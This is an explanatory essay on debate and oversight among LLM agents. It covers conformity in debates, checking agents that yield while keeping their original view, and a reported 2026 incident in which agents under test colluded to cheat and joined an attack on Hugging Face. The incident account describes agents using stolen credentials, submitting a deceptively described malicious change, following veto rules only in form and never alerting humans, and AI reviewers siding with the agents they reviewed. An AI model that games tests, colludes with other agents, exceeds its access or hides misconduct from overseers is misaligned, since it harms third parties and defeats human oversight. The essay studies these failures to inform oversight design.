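*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested groups of debating agents on logic problems. With every model, agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Pressure from a majority that started out wrong made agents less likely to correct themselves. Agents also tended to stick with their first answer. Those that started in a correct minority were more likely to keep their answer than those in a wrong minority were to change theirs. Groups seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but when they did, it improved final accuracy more than any other kind of change.

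*Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues' finding that weak models corrected only 3.6% of biased starting positions during debates, and interprets this as agents abandoning correct answers to join the majority. But agents that stuck to their first answers despite good counterarguments could also produce this result. The paper also cites Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy between agents that debated and agents that answered separately, when both groups combined their answers the same way. If that is generally true, a checking agent that argues with the acting agent may add little beyond a second vote.

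Siding with the majority is often sensible, however. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 80% of the time. They split two to one on 48% of questions. The majority is right on 38.4% of all questions and the dissenter on 9.6%, so when they split, the dissenter is wrong four times out of five. A lone checking agent's disagreement is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the agent has to offer something the others can verify, such as a failed test or the text of the rule.

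An agent may also give way without changing its mind. *Silent Dissent* (2026) adapts the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave wrong answers to easy questions after actors had all done so. An agent first completed a factual statement alone, then scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Completing the statement required an intermediate step, such as identifying the country where a landmark stands before naming that country's capital.

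The researchers then looked at the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, and found that agents that had yielded still represented the premise behind their original answer. This doesn't prove that the agents privately believed the premise, because a model can hold information that no longer affects what it says. But it is a reason to distrust a consensus reached through discussion. If a checking agent yields during a debate, a human who reads only the outcome won't know that it objected. An operator can reduce this risk by recording the checking agent's verdict before it sees anyone else's answer.

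### Holds and vetoes in the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how agents treated each other's objections outside a designed game. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible to complete as intended. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, mostly to look for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face as part of that effort.

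No operator had given any of these agents authority over the others, but they developed conventions for asking each other to wait (a "hold") or forbidding a step (a "veto"), and some agents obeyed them. One agent found email credentials on a system that others had hacked. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea. METR thinks the agent that vetoed the email was probably itself taking part in the attack.

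Other agents followed the conventions only in form, or not at all. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none arrived. This resembles evasion by a government, because the agent followed the procedure but gave nobody a real chance to object. An agent that kept to a hold complained in its reasoning that many agents were violating it.

The successful email veto is weak evidence that agents obey objections, because the agent that asked for permission already had doubts. The veto also covered only one method, and the attack continued. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when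 the attack began, over 90% joined it.

Weingast's coordination game suggests why a hold could work where an ethical objection did not. Agents working on a shared project benefit from following a common signal about who does what, whoever sends it. They have no similar reason to follow an objection to the project itself. Requests from other agents could be persuasive even when they put an agent's own task at risk. Some coordinators asked agents to take that risk so that the group could learn how the scoring worked. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to. It believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, so it may have thought it had little to lose.

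The objections also failed to reach anyone who could have stopped the attack. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans or reporting the activity outside the group, but none in which an agent did so. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it. A few took their concerns to the other agents instead, treating the group as a proper authority.

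A clear way to contact a human might have helped the agents that couldn't see how to reach one. It might not have been enough, since Ali's reviewers could refer difficult cases upwards and never did. A more reliable design would send objections to a human automatically instead of waiting for an agent to decide they are serious.

These accounts are anecdotes from one unusual incident. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal OpenAI model that was never meant for release. A researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which could explain why they treated each other's requests as instructions.

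### Reviewers that take the wrong side

METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to review the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in the time available. It found that these reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The first reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

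Here both reviewers were too lenient, so checking twice with the same model didn't help. Enforcing their verdicts would have made no difference. An acting agent does better to ignore a reviewer as poor as the small models in Ali's experiment.

Showing people the verdicts wasn't enough either. The reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could but had to defer to the reviewers on much of the rest. They still thought they could not have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI help. The reviewers were useful for finding things that a person could then verify, but they were much less dependable as judges.

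### From short games to real deployments

In the Cournot game, the firms' goal was profit, and a fine directly reduced it. Most working agents have a task to finish rather than a profit to maximise, so fines could work less well on them than in the game. But a stated rule could work better on an agent that has no profit to gain by breaking it.

Models also differ too much for one to represent the rest. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a ten-round public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. People usually contribute less as such a game goes on, but at every size the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. They didn't drop in the last round even when Teo announced it, although by then an agent could keep its tokens without affecting anyone's later behaviour. Teo concludes that the models recognise the kind of game and choose a strategy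 to match, but don't revise it in response to the other players. If so, punishing such a model might teach it very little.

But Teo also describes a benchmark by Affonso, in which 25 models played 38 games. The most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least, and in games with a known end the models stopped cooperating in the last round. Teo's result comes from a working draft about a single, older family of models, so it may not apply to other models. The models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* are also old, from 2024 and early 2025.

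The Hugging Face incident is the best reason not to extrapolate from the games. In the public goods games, the o1 models often contributed little to the common pot. But METR didn't notice the agents in the 2026 incident free-riding on each other's work, and some risked their own tasks to help the group. The findings don't contradict each other, because these were different models in a very different setting. Still, someone who had seen only the game results might wrongly have expected a group of reasoning models to be too selfish to organise a large attack.
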